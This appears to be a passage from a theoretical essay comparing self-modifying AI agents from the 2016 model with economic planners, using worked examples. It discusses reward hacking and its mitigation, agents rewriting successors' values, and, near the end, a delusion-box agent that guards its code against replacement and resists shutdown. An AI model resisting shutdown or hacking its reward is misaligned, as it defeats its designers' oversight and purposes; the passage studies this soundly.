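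A small change to the three-path example makes the ignorant agent behave like the naive planner. Suppose an agent that continues past the first period must replace u₁ with the second self's utility function. The ignorant agent still values continuing at 9 and stopping at 8, so it continues and gets 5, as the naive planner does. Like the naive planner, it now faces a change it cannot prevent. The 2016 model doesn't allow this restriction, because its agent can always select its present utility function again.

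### How each type loses

By Theorem 15, an ignorant agent that can keep u₁ is indifferent between keeping it and adopting the second self's function. Keeping u₁ gives the agent 9 and adopting the other function gives it 5, so the result depends on how it breaks the tie.

If the agent installs the other function with probability q, its average result, judged by u₁, is 9 − 4q. When q is above one quarter, this is less than the 8 it would have got by stopping in the first period. Deciding by coin toss (q = 1/2) gives an average of 7. An agent that changes itself only for a strict improvement always gets 9, which is more than a sophisticated planner can get without a way to commit.

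Even a small chance of breaking a tie the wrong way matters over a long life. If an agent has a 1% chance of installing a different function at each step, its original function has only about a 37% chance of lasting 100 steps. Any ignorant successor is also indifferent, so it has no reason to change back.

The naive planner loses even without a tie. His first self gets 5 every time and cannot avoid the loss by resolving not to change his preferences, because they change anyway.

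Ties can still affect a naive planner's result. Lattimore and Hutter point out that different ways of breaking ties can give the mixed policy different values, whereas all optimal policies for a single list of weights have the same value by those weights. They don't illustrate this, but a small change to their example does. If the second self's weights are 3 and 2 instead of 3 and 1, it values both (1, 3, 0) and (1, 1, 3) at 9. The first self then gets 5 or 9, depending on which path the second self takes. The ignorant agent's tie differs because it is between two successors rather than two paths, and the present self breaks it rather than the later one.

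### A harmful change that comes with a small bonus

A tiny reward is enough to turn the ignorant agent's indifference into a preference. Suppose the agent can collect a bonus worth 0.01 to the first self, but only by continuing and installing the second self's function. The values become:

| First-period action | Ignorant value | Realistic value |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 8 | 8 |
| Continue and keep u₁ | 9 | 9 |
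| Continue, install the second self's function and collect the bonus | 9.01 | 5.01 |

The ignorant agent now strictly prefers the harmful change, however it breaks ties. It expects to gain 0.01, for a total of 9.01, but it gets 5.01 and so loses 3.99. A smaller bonus would have the same effect, because the agent leaves the harm out of its calculation. The realistic agent counts the harm and keeps u₁.

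In the 2016 model, the agent can combine any action in the world with any modification, so it could collect the bonus and keep u₁. This example rules that out by bundling the action with the modification. If the environment instead gave the bonus for the rewrite itself, its response would depend on the modification, which would break the assumption of modification independence. In both cases Theorem 15 no longer applies to the choice, because it compares policies that differ only in the modification they make.

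Bundling may be the more natural assumption for a physical machine. A rover might save a few seconds by driving over a rock that damages its computer, and it couldn't take the shortcut without the damage. An ignorant rover would take the shortcut every time, so its losses would be as systematic as a naive planner's.

An agent can also accept harmful changes when it predicts its successors correctly but is slightly careless. Tětek and colleagues study an agent in the 2016 model whose first choice may fall short of the best available value by up to ε. They prove that by step t its expected shortfall from then on can be at most

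ε / γ^(t−1), or 1/(1 − γ) if that is smaller,

where γ is the discount factor. They also show that some agents come within a factor of γ of this limit. If ε is 0.01 and γ is 0.9, the limit reaches 10 by step 67. That is the most an agent can lose, so from then on there is no guarantee at all. This happens because a loss of 10 at step 67 counts for less than 0.01 at step 1, and a careless agent may therefore install a successor that will cause it.

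Mistaken beliefs about the environment do not compound in this way. Tětek and colleagues also consider "ε-ignorant" agents, which choose perfectly given their beliefs but are wrong by up to ε about the probabilities of what they will observe. With the same numbers, such an agent's shortfall never exceeds about 1.65, however long it runs, because it still correctly predicts which policy it will follow. The ignorant agent of 2016, by contrast, may have perfect beliefs about the environment but uses the wrong policy to calculate its own later actions.

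### Why neither type pays for commitment

The ignorant agent would give up nothing for a lock on its utility function, just as the naive planner would give up nothing to bind his second self, because each already expects 9. In the example with the bonus, the ignorant agent would even give up as much as 0.01 to avoid the lock, because the lock would stop it from collecting the bonus.

Miller and Yampolskiy give an example of a naive planner that gains the power to rewrite itself. The planner, an AGI, weights a reward t days away by 1/(1 + t). On Monday it knows that on Tuesday it will choose between a reward of 16 that day and one of 30 on Wednesday. On Monday it values these at 8 and 10, so it plans to wait. On Tuesday it values them at 16 and 15, so it takes the 16.

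The AGI could prevent this by rewriting its utility function on Monday so that its later selves keep using Monday's weights. By Monday's standard, the rewrite is worth 2 to a sophisticated AGI, the difference between 10 and 8. Miller and Yampolskiy don't work out the naive case, but a naive AGI already expects to wait, so the rewrite is worth nothing to it. A naive planner that can modify itself is therefore indifferent to free self-modification, as the ignorant agent is.

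### An agent may know better and still plan this way

Strotz's naive planner has a false belief about how he will behave later, and experience may correct that belief. Everitt and colleagues define the ignorant agent by how it values actions, so it need not have any false belief. It could correctly predict that a successor will take (1, 3, 0) and still rank its own actions as if the result will be (1, 1, 3).

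Experience would not necessarily change how such an agent chooses. It could observe many modified successors abandoning its plans and accurately predict that the next one would too, but its value function would still not include that prediction. Making it behave like a sophisticated planner would require changing how it values actions.

Common training methods may produce this kind of valuation without anyone intending it. Everitt and colleagues (2021) suggest that Q-learning may naturally produce TI-ignoring agents, while some variants of SARSA may produce TI-considering ones. Q-learning estimates an action's value by assuming the agent will choose the best available action at the next step. SARSA uses the action the agent actually takes next, so its estimates can reflect changes in the agent's later behaviour.

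Designers may also choose a TI-ignoring agent on purpose, for instance so that they can change its reward function later. It can be simpler to build, since it doesn't have to work out how a new reward function would alter its later actions. It plans like a naive planner, but nobody involved needs to be mistaken about what it will do.

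## Is the realistic agent a sophisticated planner or a precommitting one?

The realistic agent chooses as a sophisticated planner does, judging the future by its present utility function and correctly predicting what its successors will do. But in the 2016 model it gets a precommitting planner's result, because it can keep its utility function at every step without giving anything up, and so never has to plan around a successor that disagrees with it.

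### The case for each answer

The realistic agent's value function supports the view that it is a sophisticated planner. Everitt and colleagues define the function so that an action's value depends on what the policy it installs will do. The agent must therefore work out how its successor will behave before it can value its own action. Selden and Wei's sophisticated planner calculates in the same order.

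The realistic agent also behaves like the sophisticated planner when it can't influence its successor's preferences. In the three-path example, if the second self will have weights of 3 and 1 whatever the first self does, the realistic agent stops and takes 8.

The case for calling the realistic agent a precommitting planner rests on the results in the 2016 model. In that model, the agent can continue and keep u₁, which gives it 9, the same result the precommitting planner gets. Theorem 16 generalises this to show that every later policy acts as well, judged by u₁, as the original policy would have.

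The difference between 8 and 9 comes from the agent's options, since it chooses the same way in both cases. The realistic agent therefore better matches the sophisticated planner, and a precommitting planner is a realistic agent that can also control its successor. None of the papers draws this conclusion, but it follows from their definitions. The 2016 model is unusual because its agent can commit without penalty and without changing anything.

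### What the power to rewrite is worth

The preferences of Strotz's planner change unless he acts to prevent it. A realistic agent is in the same position if the second self's weights will be 3 and 1 unless the first self rewrites them. If the rewrite reduces first-self value by c units, continuing after it is worth 9 − c. The agent rewrites the weights if c is less than 1 and otherwise stops.

| First self's power over the second self's weights | Realistic agent gets | Naive planner gets |
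|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 5 |
| Can rewrite them for free | 9 | 9 or 5, depending on how it breaks a tie |
| Can rewrite them at a cost c below 1 | 9 − c | 5 |
| Can rewrite them at a cost above 1 | 8 | 5 |

Lattimore and Hutter don't consider rewriting, but these values follow from their numbers. The first self gives the first period a weight of 2, so half a unit of reward in that period adds one unit of value. The agent would accept a first reward of 0.5 instead of 1 in return for the power to rewrite.

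The naive planner would gain the most from a rewrite, which would raise its result from 5 to 9, but it would give up nothing to get one. The realistic agent would give up as much as 1, its entire gain. The amount an agent would give up for commitment is therefore a poor guide to how much it needs commitment.

A rewrite may also fail. If it works with probability s, and the first self can't check before continuing, the plan is worth 9s + 5(1 − s), or 5 + 4s. This is more than 8 only if s is above 0.75. With a 90% chance of success, the agent would give up at most 0.6 in payoff to attempt the rewrite. With a 70% chance, it would stop even if the attempt meant giving up nothing.

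### Binding a later self and rewriting it

Strotz's devices limit what the later self can do, whereas a rewrite changes what that self wants. In the passage Strotz quotes from the *Odyssey*, Odysseus expects to beg for release from the ropes, but after a successful rewrite he would not want to be released.

In the three-path example, a bound second self follows (1, 1, 3) although it would rather take (1, 3, 0). If the first self instead gives it weights of 1 and 2, it follows the plan willingly. The conflict disappears only because the first self has replaced a second self that disagreed with the plan with one that agrees. Someone who shares Strotz's doubts about ranking one self above another may not find this any fairer than binding the second self.

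Rewriting has a practical advantage when the later self will know more. Suppose the final reward of 3 fails to arrive with probability p, and the second self learns before choosing whether it will arrive.

- A bound second self must follow the plan even if that leaves the first self with only 3, so the average is 9 − 6p, as before.
- A rewritten second self switches to (1, 3, 0) if the final reward isn't coming. The first self then gets 5 instead of 3, so the average is 9 − 4p.

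Stopping is still worth 8, so binding is worthwhile only if p is below one sixth, while rewriting is worthwhile for p up to one quarter. A successor with the right preferences can keep its options open, as Strotz thought people like to do, and use them as the first self would have wished. This calculation extends the published example and assumes that the rewrite introduces no errors.

### Why an inconsistent agent would change its discounting

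Omohundro expected an agent to protect its utility function. An agent with consistent preferences can do so by not modifying its code, because its later selves will rank the remaining futures as it does now.

If an agent's discount weights depend on distance from the present and don't shrink geometrically, its unchanged code will rank the same futures differently as time passes. An agent that foresees this will want to change its code to preserve its current ranking. This is the motive Omohundro described, but here it leads the agent to modify itself.

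Lattimore and Hutter's condition for time-consistency, their Theorem 13, shows which change is enough. Since each later self's weights must be a rescaled copy of the first self's, the first self can set

d^k_t = d^1_t for every k and every t ≥ k.

Here d^k_t is the weight that the self at step k gives to a reward at step t. The rule attaches the weights to calendar dates, so they no longer move with the agent.

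To show that selves must have the same discount ratios to agree on every choice, Lattimore and Hutter use a choice between a reward of r at date t₁ and a reward of 1 at a later date t₂. The self at step k prefers the earlier reward if r is greater than d^k_{t₂}/d^k_{t₁}. If two selves have different ratios, they will disagree whenever r lies between them. In the three-path example, the ratio for periods two and three is 2 for the first self and 1/3 for the second, so with r = 1 the first self would wait and the second would take the earlier reward.

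The theorem covers every environment, so an agent that knows which choice is coming may need a smaller change. In the three-path example, the second self will follow the plan if its weight for period three is more than two thirds of its weight for period two. Equal weights are enough, because the second self then values (1, 1, 3) at 4 and (1, 3, 0) at 3. A second self with equal weights could still disagree with the first about some other choice.

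Attaching weights to dates can greatly change an agent's later behaviour. Lattimore and Hutter list several discount functions, and in two cases attaching one function's weights to dates produces another function on the list, though they don't point this out. One form of *hyperbolic discounting* gives a reward n steps away a weight of 1/(1 + n)^β, where β is greater than 1. If the first self attaches these weights to dates, a reward at step t has a weight of 1/t^β for every later self. Lattimore and Hutter call this *power discounting*, and under it an agent looks further ahead as it ages. With β = 2, the original agent always gives the next step a quarter of the weight of the present one, while the rewritten agent at step 100 gives it about 98%.

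The rewrite can also preserve short-sightedness. Lattimore and Hutter's agent that waits forever for a larger reward counts only rewards from the current step and the next. If its first self fixes those weights to steps 1 and 2, the second self stops and takes 2/3 instead of ending up with nothing. But the fixed weights are zero from step 3 onwards, so a successor that kept them would be indifferent to everything after step 2. The first self has no reason to avoid this, because it gives those later steps no weight either.

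An agent that can choose only its next self's weights needs no other commitment device, provided each successor can do the same. The second self will judge by the first self's weights, so it will have reason to pass them on to the third.

### Why Hibbard's agent leaves its discounting alone

Hibbard concluded from his proposition on self-modification that an agent "will not choose to modify its utility function or temporal discount". This seems to contradict the argument for rewriting, but the proposition assumes a constant geometric discount. Hibbard's general framework allows other discount functions, including the moving window used by some of Ring and Orseau's agents. He replaced them with a constant γ in the section on self-modification to get a simple recursive formula for a policy's value.

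That choice excludes the agents that have a reason to change their discounting. Hibbard's proof relies on each self choosing the policy that the previous self would also rank highest from that point on. In the three-path example, the second self's best policy takes (1, 3, 0), which the first self ranks below (1, 1, 3). The first self would strictly gain by replacing that policy, so the rewrite would be allowed even under Hibbard's rule that an agent changes itself only for a strict gain.

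An agent's preferences can be consistent over time and still be wrong. Tětek and colleagues consider "impatient" agents, which discount geometrically but more steeply than their designers intended. They give the same limit on how much such an agent can lose whether or not it can modify itself. The agent won't make its impatience worse, but it also has no reason to correct it. Foreseeing its own behaviour gives an agent a reason to remove conflicts between its selves, and these selves don't conflict because they are all equally impatient.

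This also helps explain why Everitt and colleagues warn that realistic agents may stop exploring or learning their values. If designers plan for the agent's utility function to change with experience, its successor will have different preferences. If they make the agent explore at random, its successor will sometimes depart from the best plan. In both cases the present agent has a precommitting planner's reason to intervene, even with geometric discounting, and doing so would defeat the designers' purpose.

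### The simpleton offer

A realistic agent will give up its ability to choose if the reward is large enough. It would accept the Simpleton Gambit, and so lose all its later choices, because the gambit offers more reward than it could get in any other way. According to LessWrong, any utility-maximising agent would do the same.

In the three-path example, suppose the first self can have a reward of r in each of the three periods in return for making no further choices. Its weights add up to 5, so the offer is worth 5r. A sophisticated planner with no way to commit accepts if r is above 1.6, since it would otherwise get 8. An agent that can keep its weights expects 9, so it accepts only if r is above 1.8. The naive planner also expects 9, so if r is 1.7, it turns down an offer worth 8.5 and ends up with 5.

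The risk of a false offer raises these thresholds. Suppose r is 2 and the offer may be a trick that leaves the agent with nothing. A planner that cannot commit accepts if it is more than 80% sure the offer is genuine, while an agent that can keep its weights has to be more than 90% sure.

A time-inconsistent agent may want to become a simpleton even without a bribe. If the simpleton's only action is to continue, it will follow (1, 1, 3), which is worth 9 to the first self. Losing the ability to choose then works as a commitment device, and a sophisticated planner with no other commitment device would give up as much as 1 unit for it.

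Ring and Orseau describe a reinforcement-learning agent that can run either its own code or a simpleton's. The agent has a delusion box, which can alter the reward it observes. Its own code can set the box to show the maximum reward at every step, while the simpleton's always sets it to zero. They argue that the agent's best policy is then to protect its own code from being replaced, as an agent that cared only about survival would.

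Both decisions come from comparing the futures that the two successors would produce. Theorem 16 doesn't rule out accepting the simpleton offer, because the 2016 model doesn't let the environment respond to a modification. Orseau and Ring's environment can read the agent's code, so it can reward the agent for becoming a simpleton.

### A learning algorithm that screens its own experience

A practical algorithm can't calculate the realistic value function exactly, but it can compare what it would become with and without a particular change. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) tests such a method against reward hacking, in which a learner earns more observed reward while doing worse at the intended task.

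The method treats each new piece of experience as a possible self-modification. Each piece records a state, an action, the reward and the next state. If the reward differs enough from what the agent's learned model predicts, the agent runs a check:

1. It makes two copies of itself and trains them for the same number of updates, one with the new experience and one without it.
2. It estimates how much reward each resulting policy would earn, using its current reward model and value function for both.
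3. It keeps the experience if including it does not lower the estimate. Otherwise it discards the experience and restarts the episode.

One test environment contains diamonds, which give a reward of 1 per step, and rocks, which give −1. A switch changes the observed reward for rocks to 10, although the designers still want diamonds. An ordinary learner exploits the switch. The screened learner predicts that training on the rock rewards would produce a worse policy by its current estimates, so it rejects them.

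Opryshko and colleagues ran the method on four grid-based tasks and three simulated robot tasks, with ten random seeds for each. The ordinary learners hacked their rewards, while the screened learners performed about as well as learners trained on the true reward. On the robot tasks, policies that stopped learning after their initial training did substantially worse, so refusing every change would have worked much less well than judging each one.

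The check closely resembles the realistic agent's valuation, since it predicts what a modified successor would do and judges the result by the agent's current values. It also works like precommitment, because it stops the agent from learning preferences that its current self would reject. However, an ordinary learning algorithm still chooses the agent's actions. The agent screens experiences after they happen, rather than avoiding actions that would teach it those preferences.

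The agent's standard of judgement also changes over time, because experience that passes the check updates the reward model and value function that the agent uses to judge later experience. If the agent's estimate of a policy's true return is never wrong by more than ε, accepting one piece of experience can lower the return by at most 2ε compared with leaving it out. That limit applies to each decision separately, so small losses could presumably add up.

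The results also depended on help from the researchers. The method needs initial data without reward hacking, and for the grid tasks they collected it in versions where hacking was impossible. In most experiments the agent used the environment's true dynamics to predict each policy's results. The realistic agent of 2016 has similar advantages, since it starts with u₁ and knows what each modification does.

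### Coding agents that revise their own values

Language-model agents can rewrite the instructions that guide their successors, but there is only weak evidence that they do so the way realistic agents would. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 a short statement of values and had it improve a program over 15 sessions of up to 30 minutes each. The agent kept nothing between sessions except the files it saved.

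In the main experiment, the software restored the original values before every session. In a follow-up, the agent could edit them and pass the new version on. The task came from a programming contest and involved drawing a polygon that met certain constraints. Liang and colleagues ran each version ten times and measured the final programs on test cases the agent had not seen. The average scores were:

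| Starting values | Values fixed | Agent could revise them |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | 571,927 | 557,242 |
| Conservation (preferring proven methods) | 511,544 | 536,851 |
| Self-enhancement | 546,739 | 540,794 |
| Self-transcendence | 559,474 | 548,128 |
| Unrelated text of similar length | 549,616 | 542,313 |
| No values | 550,220 | 552,375 |

The gap between the highest and lowest averages shrank from about 60,400 to 20,400. Only the fall for openness (p = 0.009) and the rise for conservation (p = 0.045) were statistically significant, and the second is only modest evidence because there were six comparisons. In a preliminary reading of the revised statements, most had become highly specific to the task, and they tended to grow to several times their original length.

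The follow-up has the same basic structure as the 2016 model, because each session acts on the task and chooses the values its successor will read. The main experiment bound the successors from outside by restoring the original values. This raised the test scores of agents that started with openness and lowered the scores of those that started with conservation.

If the starting statement were the agent's utility function, a realistic agent would keep it or make only changes that were harmless by its standard. The heavy rewriting doesn't look like that, although some of it may have been a faithful attempt to apply general values to a specific task. If the agent's real goal were a high score, the statement would be part of its policy, and a realistic agent would revise it only when it expected the change not to lower the score. The agents that started with openness lost about 14,700 points,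 so on this reading they predicted the effects of their revisions badly. But they could measure their progress only on practice cases, and the test scores don't show what they expected their successors to do.

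## Does the hedonistic agent have an economic counterpart?

The hedonistic agent has no counterpart among Strotz's planners, who all judge the future by their present preferences. It is closer to the people in some later economic models, whose choices change their tastes and who care how satisfied they will be afterwards. Unlike the hedonistic agent, though, these people can't simply choose to be satisfied by everything.

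### Why none of Strotz's planners fits

*Changing Utility Functions and Two-System Economic Models* (Shefrin, 2025) restates Strotz's problem with a separate utility function for each date. At date 1, every planner judges outcomes by the date-1 function, and a sophisticated planner uses the later functions only to predict what later selves will do. None of the planners rates an outcome higher because a later self will like it.

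The hedonistic agent scores each step with the utility function that its action at that step selects, so its current function plays no part in its choice. Whichever functions it installs, its later selves rank the remaining options as it does, because they discount geometrically and score each step in the same way. The agent is therefore time-consistent and has no conflict with its later selves to overlook, allow for or prevent. This follows from Everitt and colleagues' definition, though they don't point it out.

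A time-consistent agent can still do badly by the first self's standard. In the three-path example, the hedonistic agent can install a function that gives every path the maximum score. It is then content with any path, so it may end up with 5, 8 or 9 by the first self's weights. If it tosses a coin at each choice, it averages 7.5, less than the 8 it could have guaranteed by stopping.

### Tastes that depend on past choices

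Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, describe a person who allows for the effect of present consumption on later tastes. She consumes an addictive good, c, and an ordinary one, y. A stock, S, sums up her past consumption of the addictive good and affects how much she enjoys it now. She maximises

U = ∫₀ᵀ e^(−σt) · u[y(t), c(t), S(t)] dt,

and the stock changes according to

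Ṡ(t) = c(t) − δS(t) − h[D(t)].

T is the length of her life, σ is the rate at which she discounts the future, and Ṡ is the rate at which the stock changes. Consumption adds to the stock, and the effects of past consumption wear off at the rate δ. She can also spend D to change the stock, and h gives the effect of that spending.

In this model, the utility of a cigarette at age 40 depends on the stock at 40. A 20-year-old deciding whether to smoke values that later cigarette by the tastes she will have at 40, much as the hedonistic agent scores each step by the function it will have at that step. If the good is harmful, a larger stock lowers the utility she gets from the same amount. She adds this future loss to the market price and consumes only as much as the pleasure justifies. Someone who discounts the future heavily gives the loss little weight and so is more prone to harmful addictions.

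A harmful addiction therefore makes a person harder to satisfy, while the hedonistic agent changes itself to become easier to satisfy.

Becker and Murphy describe the addict as having "stable preferences" because the function u stays the same and only the stock changes. Selden and Wei's definition of changing tastes supports this description. They count tastes as changed only if the second self ranks the remaining options differently from the first self, given what the person consumed in the first period. A rational addict's selves rank these options the same way. In the terms of the 2016 model, she has a single utility function that depends on her history, and she never modifies it.

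Describing the hedonistic agent in the same way would conflict with the 2016 model, which requires utility functions to ignore the agent's modifications. The agent's one fixed function would score each step by whatever function the agent had just installed, so it would depend on those modifications. This comparison is an inference from the two sets of definitions.

### Caring about later tastes but mispredicting them

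People often know that their tastes will change but expect too small a change. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, give this tendency a simple formula. Let u(c, s) be the utility of consuming c in state s, where the state might be a level of hunger or addiction. A person who is now in state s′ predicts her utility in a later state s to be

ũ(c, s | s′) = (1 − α) · u(c, s) + α · u(c, s′).

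She predicts her later tastes correctly if α is 0, and expects them to stay as they are now if α is 1. She chooses the plan with the highest total predicted utility and assumes she will keep to it.

Loewenstein and colleagues cite an experiment in which Read and van Leeuwen asked office workers to choose a snack for the following week. The percentages who chose an unhealthy snack were:

| Hunger when choosing | Expected to be hungry | Expected to be full |
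|---|---|---|
| Hungry | 78% | 42% |
| Full | 56% | 26% |

If the choices of workers whose hunger would not change show people's true preferences, 26% of the hungry workers who expected to be full should have chosen an unhealthy snack. Instead, 42% did, so they allowed for only part of the change in their hunger. The workers who were full and expected to be hungry made the opposite mistake and chose unhealthy snacks too rarely.

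Projection bias can make plans time-inconsistent even when a person's true preferences are consistent, because her predictions of her future tastes shift with her current tastes. Loewenstein and colleagues give the example of a stressed student who starts smoking and plans to quit after graduation, but by then is addicted and carries on. They also show that a person forming a habit tends to consume too much early in life. For Strotz's planner, the conflict lies in the preferences themselves, so better predictions would not remove it.

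The three-path example shows what difference it makes to care about later tastes. Suppose the second self's weights will be 3 and 1 whatever the first self does, and treat this as a change of taste. The first period's reward still has a weight of 2. A person with projection bias predicts these values:

| Path | Predicted value | If α = 0 | If α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0) | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| (1, 3, 0) | 11 − 6α | 11 | 5 |
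| (1, 1, 3) | 8 + α | 8 | 9 |

With α at 0, the person with projection bias goes on and takes (1, 3, 0). A sophisticated planner has equally good foresight but stops, because (1, 3, 0) is worth only 5 by the first self's weights. If α is above 3/7, the person with projection bias plans on (1, 1, 3) and changes her mind in period two.

At α = 1 her numbers and behaviour are the same as the naive planner's. But she judges paths by the tastes she will have, and by that standard she ends up with the best one, while the naive planner loses 4 units by his own standard.

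### What a fixed rule prevents

In these models, a rule that the person cannot change links past choices to later tastes. Loewenstein and colleagues study a habit in which the utility of consumption is v(c_t − s_t), where v rises with the gap between consumption c_t and the habit stock s_t. The stock follows the rule

s_t = (1 − g) · s_{t−1} + g · c_{t−1},

where g is between 0 and 1 and sets how fast habits form and fade. A lower stock makes any amount of consumption more satisfying. If the person could set the stock directly, she would therefore make it as low as possible. But the rule allows her to lower it only by consuming less than she is used to. If g is one half, for example, she can halve her stock in one period only by consuming nothing.

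Becker and Murphy's addict has a little more control, because she can spend money to reduce her stock S. But that spending leaves less for consumption, and it changes only S, not her utility function u. The hedonistic agent can replace its utility function with one that assigns the maximum value to every outcome, and it gives up nothing to do so.

The closest economic model relaxes part of this restriction. Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, let people adopt "worldviews" that shape how they judge their experiences. Someone with worldview w who is considering worldview w′ scores the change by

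(1 − λ) · U(w′, z) + λ · U(w, z),

where z is the action that w′ would favour. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, shows how much the person relies on her present outlook. At λ = 1 she judges as the realistic agent does, and at λ = 0 as the hedonistic agent does.

In the three-path example, suppose the first self can keep its weights or adopt the second self's. Keeping them leads to (1, 1, 3), worth 9. Adopting the new ones leads to (1, 3, 0), worth 11 by the new outlook and 5 by the present one. Giving the present outlook weight λ makes the combined value 11 − 6λ, so the agent adopts the new weights if λ is below one third. The expression is the same as for projection bias, but there α measures a mistake, while λ measures how much the agent cares about its present outlook.

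Bernheim and colleagues also prove that people in their model can drift towards contentment. If one of two worldviews gives more utility whatever the person does, she eventually adopts it completely, even if λ is close to 1. She may do so in several steps, each making the next more attractive. In a naive version of the model, where she wrongly expects to keep the worldview she chooses, she may switch several times. But each switch to a new action makes her more satisfied, so she never cycles.

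She still has to choose from a given set of worldviews. If the set included one under which every action was perfectly satisfying, adopting it would be an optimal choice for a person with λ = 0, and she would then closely resemble the hedonistic agent.

### Foresight does not help the hedonistic agent

An agent can judge the future by its present preferences or by those it will have at each later moment. It can also predict its later behaviour correctly or assume that it will follow its present plan. Together, these distinctions give four combinations. The table shows what each kind of agent does in the three-path example if the second self's weights become 3 and 1 in every case. The results are valued using the first self's weights.

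| Preferences used to judge | Assumes it will follow its present plan | Predicts later behaviour correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Ignorant agent, naive planner: continues, gets 5 | Realistic agent, sophisticated planner: stops, gets 8 |
| Those held at each later moment | Hedonistic agent as defined: continues, gets 5 | Hedonistic variant, rational addict: continues, gets 5 |

Foresight changes the result only for agents that judge by present preferences. An agent that judges by later preferences plans (1, 3, 0), and its second self carries out the plan willingly, so both ways of predicting lead to the same choice. A person with projection bias falls between the rows, because she intends to judge by her later tastes but partly uses her present ones.

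Foresight also makes no difference to a hedonistic agent that can choose any utility function, since Theorem 14 holds whether or not the agent correctly predicts how its successor will behave. The variant that predicts correctly foresees that its successor may play terrible chess, but it changes its utility function anyway because the successor will be fully satisfied.

### Should later preferences count?

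Philosophers disagree about whether a person's future preferences should influence what she does now. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, imagines a young Russian nobleman who will inherit land and wants to give it to the peasants. He expects his ideals to fade with age, so he signs a document giving the land away, which only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise not to revoke it even if he later asks. If he does ask, she may feel that she made the promise to the young man, and that the older man cannot release her from it.

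The nobleman is a precommitting planner who gives his later preferences no weight. If he gave them full weight, he would have much less reason to bind himself, since his older self would rather keep the land.

Pettigrew (2018) gives a similar example in *Choosing for Changing Selves*. Fernando can make a binding commitment to donate 10% of his pension payments to charity. He approves of this now, but knows that once he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children. In both cases, the person expects his values to change no matter what he decides.

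Another of Pettigrew's examples is closer to the hedonistic agent's choice. Aneri has to choose between training as a police officer and working in conservation. The conservation job suits her present values better. But police work would probably make her value conformity more, and it would then suit her slightly better than the conservation job suits her now. A hedonistic agent in her position would join the police, while a realistic agent would choose conservation.

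Pettigrew argues for a compromise in which he treats himself as a collective of selves with different values and decides by a weighted average of their utilities. The collective may include past selves as well as present and future ones. For a present self and one later self, the average has the same form as Bernheim and colleagues' formula, with λ as the present self's weight.

Such an average requires a common scale for the different selves' utilities. Dividing the second self's weights by three, to 1 and 1/3, wouldn't change any of its choices. But its value for (1, 3, 0), including the first period, would fall from 11 to 5, and no value of λ would then make adopting its outlook the better choice. Strotz's planners don't have this problem because they never add one self's utility to another's. The 2016 model puts every utility function on a scale from 0 to 1, but a score of 1 may still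 not be worth the same to each self.

Self-modification creates a further problem, because an agent can create a satisfied later self. Suppose the agent can change its function only in the first period, and one of the available functions values every path at 20. An agent that gives 90% of the weight to its present preferences and 10% to those of its later self values stopping and installing that function at 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 8, or 9.2. It values keeping its present function at only 9, so it would give up its best plan to create the satisfied later self. Pettigrew doesn't consider this example, which extends the published numbers.

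One possible response is to ignore any preferences that the choice itself creates. Nudges, which steer people's decisions without forcing them, raise a related worry. One test of a nudge's legitimacy is whether the person approves of it afterwards. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein objected that a nudge may lead to an experience that changes the person's values, so that she approves only because of the change. Pettigrew proposes a different test, based on his account of choosing for several selves. The hedonistic agent is an extreme case of the same problem, since it will approve of its modification whatever the results.

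But ignoring all such preferences would also exclude many that seem to deserve weight. Pettigrew took up the subject while deciding whether to adopt a child. He had watched friends become parents and come to value time with their children more than what they had given up. Someone who thinks a future parent's values should count needs a reason to exclude the contented chess player's. One possible reason is that the parent still cares about what happens to the child, while the chess player no longer cares how it plays.

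### From contentment to survival

An agent that is already fully satisfied may still have a reason to stop others from changing it. Ring and Orseau's reinforcement-learning agent, for example, gets the maximum reward from its delusion box but would lose it if a simpleton's code replaced its own. Ring and Orseau compare this agent with a survival agent, whose utility is 1 at each step if its original code is intact and 0 otherwise. The reinforcement-learning agent gets the full reward exactly when its code is intact, so the two agents have the same utility and behave identically.

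This result assumes that the agent already knows how its environment works, that only its own code or the simpleton's can run, and that the agent can alter the reward it observes and still receive accurate information about the world. Both agents also give equal weight to every future step up to a fixed horizon. Ring and Orseau call their reasoning an argument rather than a proof, but expect real reinforcement-learning agents to behave similarly "under reasonable circumstances".

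Suppose the agent looks 100 steps ahead and has a 1% chance of permanent replacement at each step. It expects about 63 units of reward, compared with 100 if it could remove the risk. It can gain more only by preventing its replacement, since the box already provides the maximum reward at every step it survives.

The assumption about accurate information matters because a survival agent has to notice threats. Ring and Orseau compare using the delusion box to human drug use, but point out that the reinforcement-learning agent can still reason and observe the world. Agents that seek a specific goal or correct predictions have to replace what they observe to deceive themselves, which may keep them from noticing danger. An agent that seeks knowledge also needs to survive, but survival alone doesn't satisfy it, and the box can't supply new knowledge about the world.

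The result does not apply directly to the 2016 hedonistic agent, which changes its utility function instead of falsifying its reward. In that model, nobody else can change the agent back, so Everitt and colleagues' warning about survival agents goes beyond what their theorem proves.

If someone else could shut down the contented agent, its attitude to that would depend on how it scores the steps after a shutdown. It doesn't mind being shut down if those steps count as 1, like every other step, but it will try to prevent the shutdown if they count as 0.

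## What if the agent foresees the change but misjudges it?

A planner who foresees a change in preferences but slightly underestimates it can do as badly as one who doesn't foresee it at all. But an agent that overlooks changes in its preferences loses little if the changes are small enough.

### True bias and believed bias

O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000), in *Choice and Procrastination*, introduced a formal model of the partially naive planner. In each period t, a person ranks her options by

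U_t = u_t + β · (δ·u_{t+1} + δ²·u_{t+2} + …).

Here u_t is her utility in period t, δ is an ordinary geometric discount factor, and β measures her present bias. If β is 1, she is time-consistent. If β is 0.8, she gives all future utility only 80% of the weight it would otherwise have.

The planner is certain that her later selves will have a bias of β̂, and she expects them to share this belief. If their actual bias is β, a sophisticated planner has β̂ = β, a fully naive one has β̂ = 1, and a partially naive one has a β̂ between β and 1.

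The model also requires her to make the same prediction about a given date whenever she thinks about it. *Naive Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* (Sarver, 2024) shows that without this requirement, even a person with β̂ = β could put a task off forever, because each day she could expect to do it the next day.

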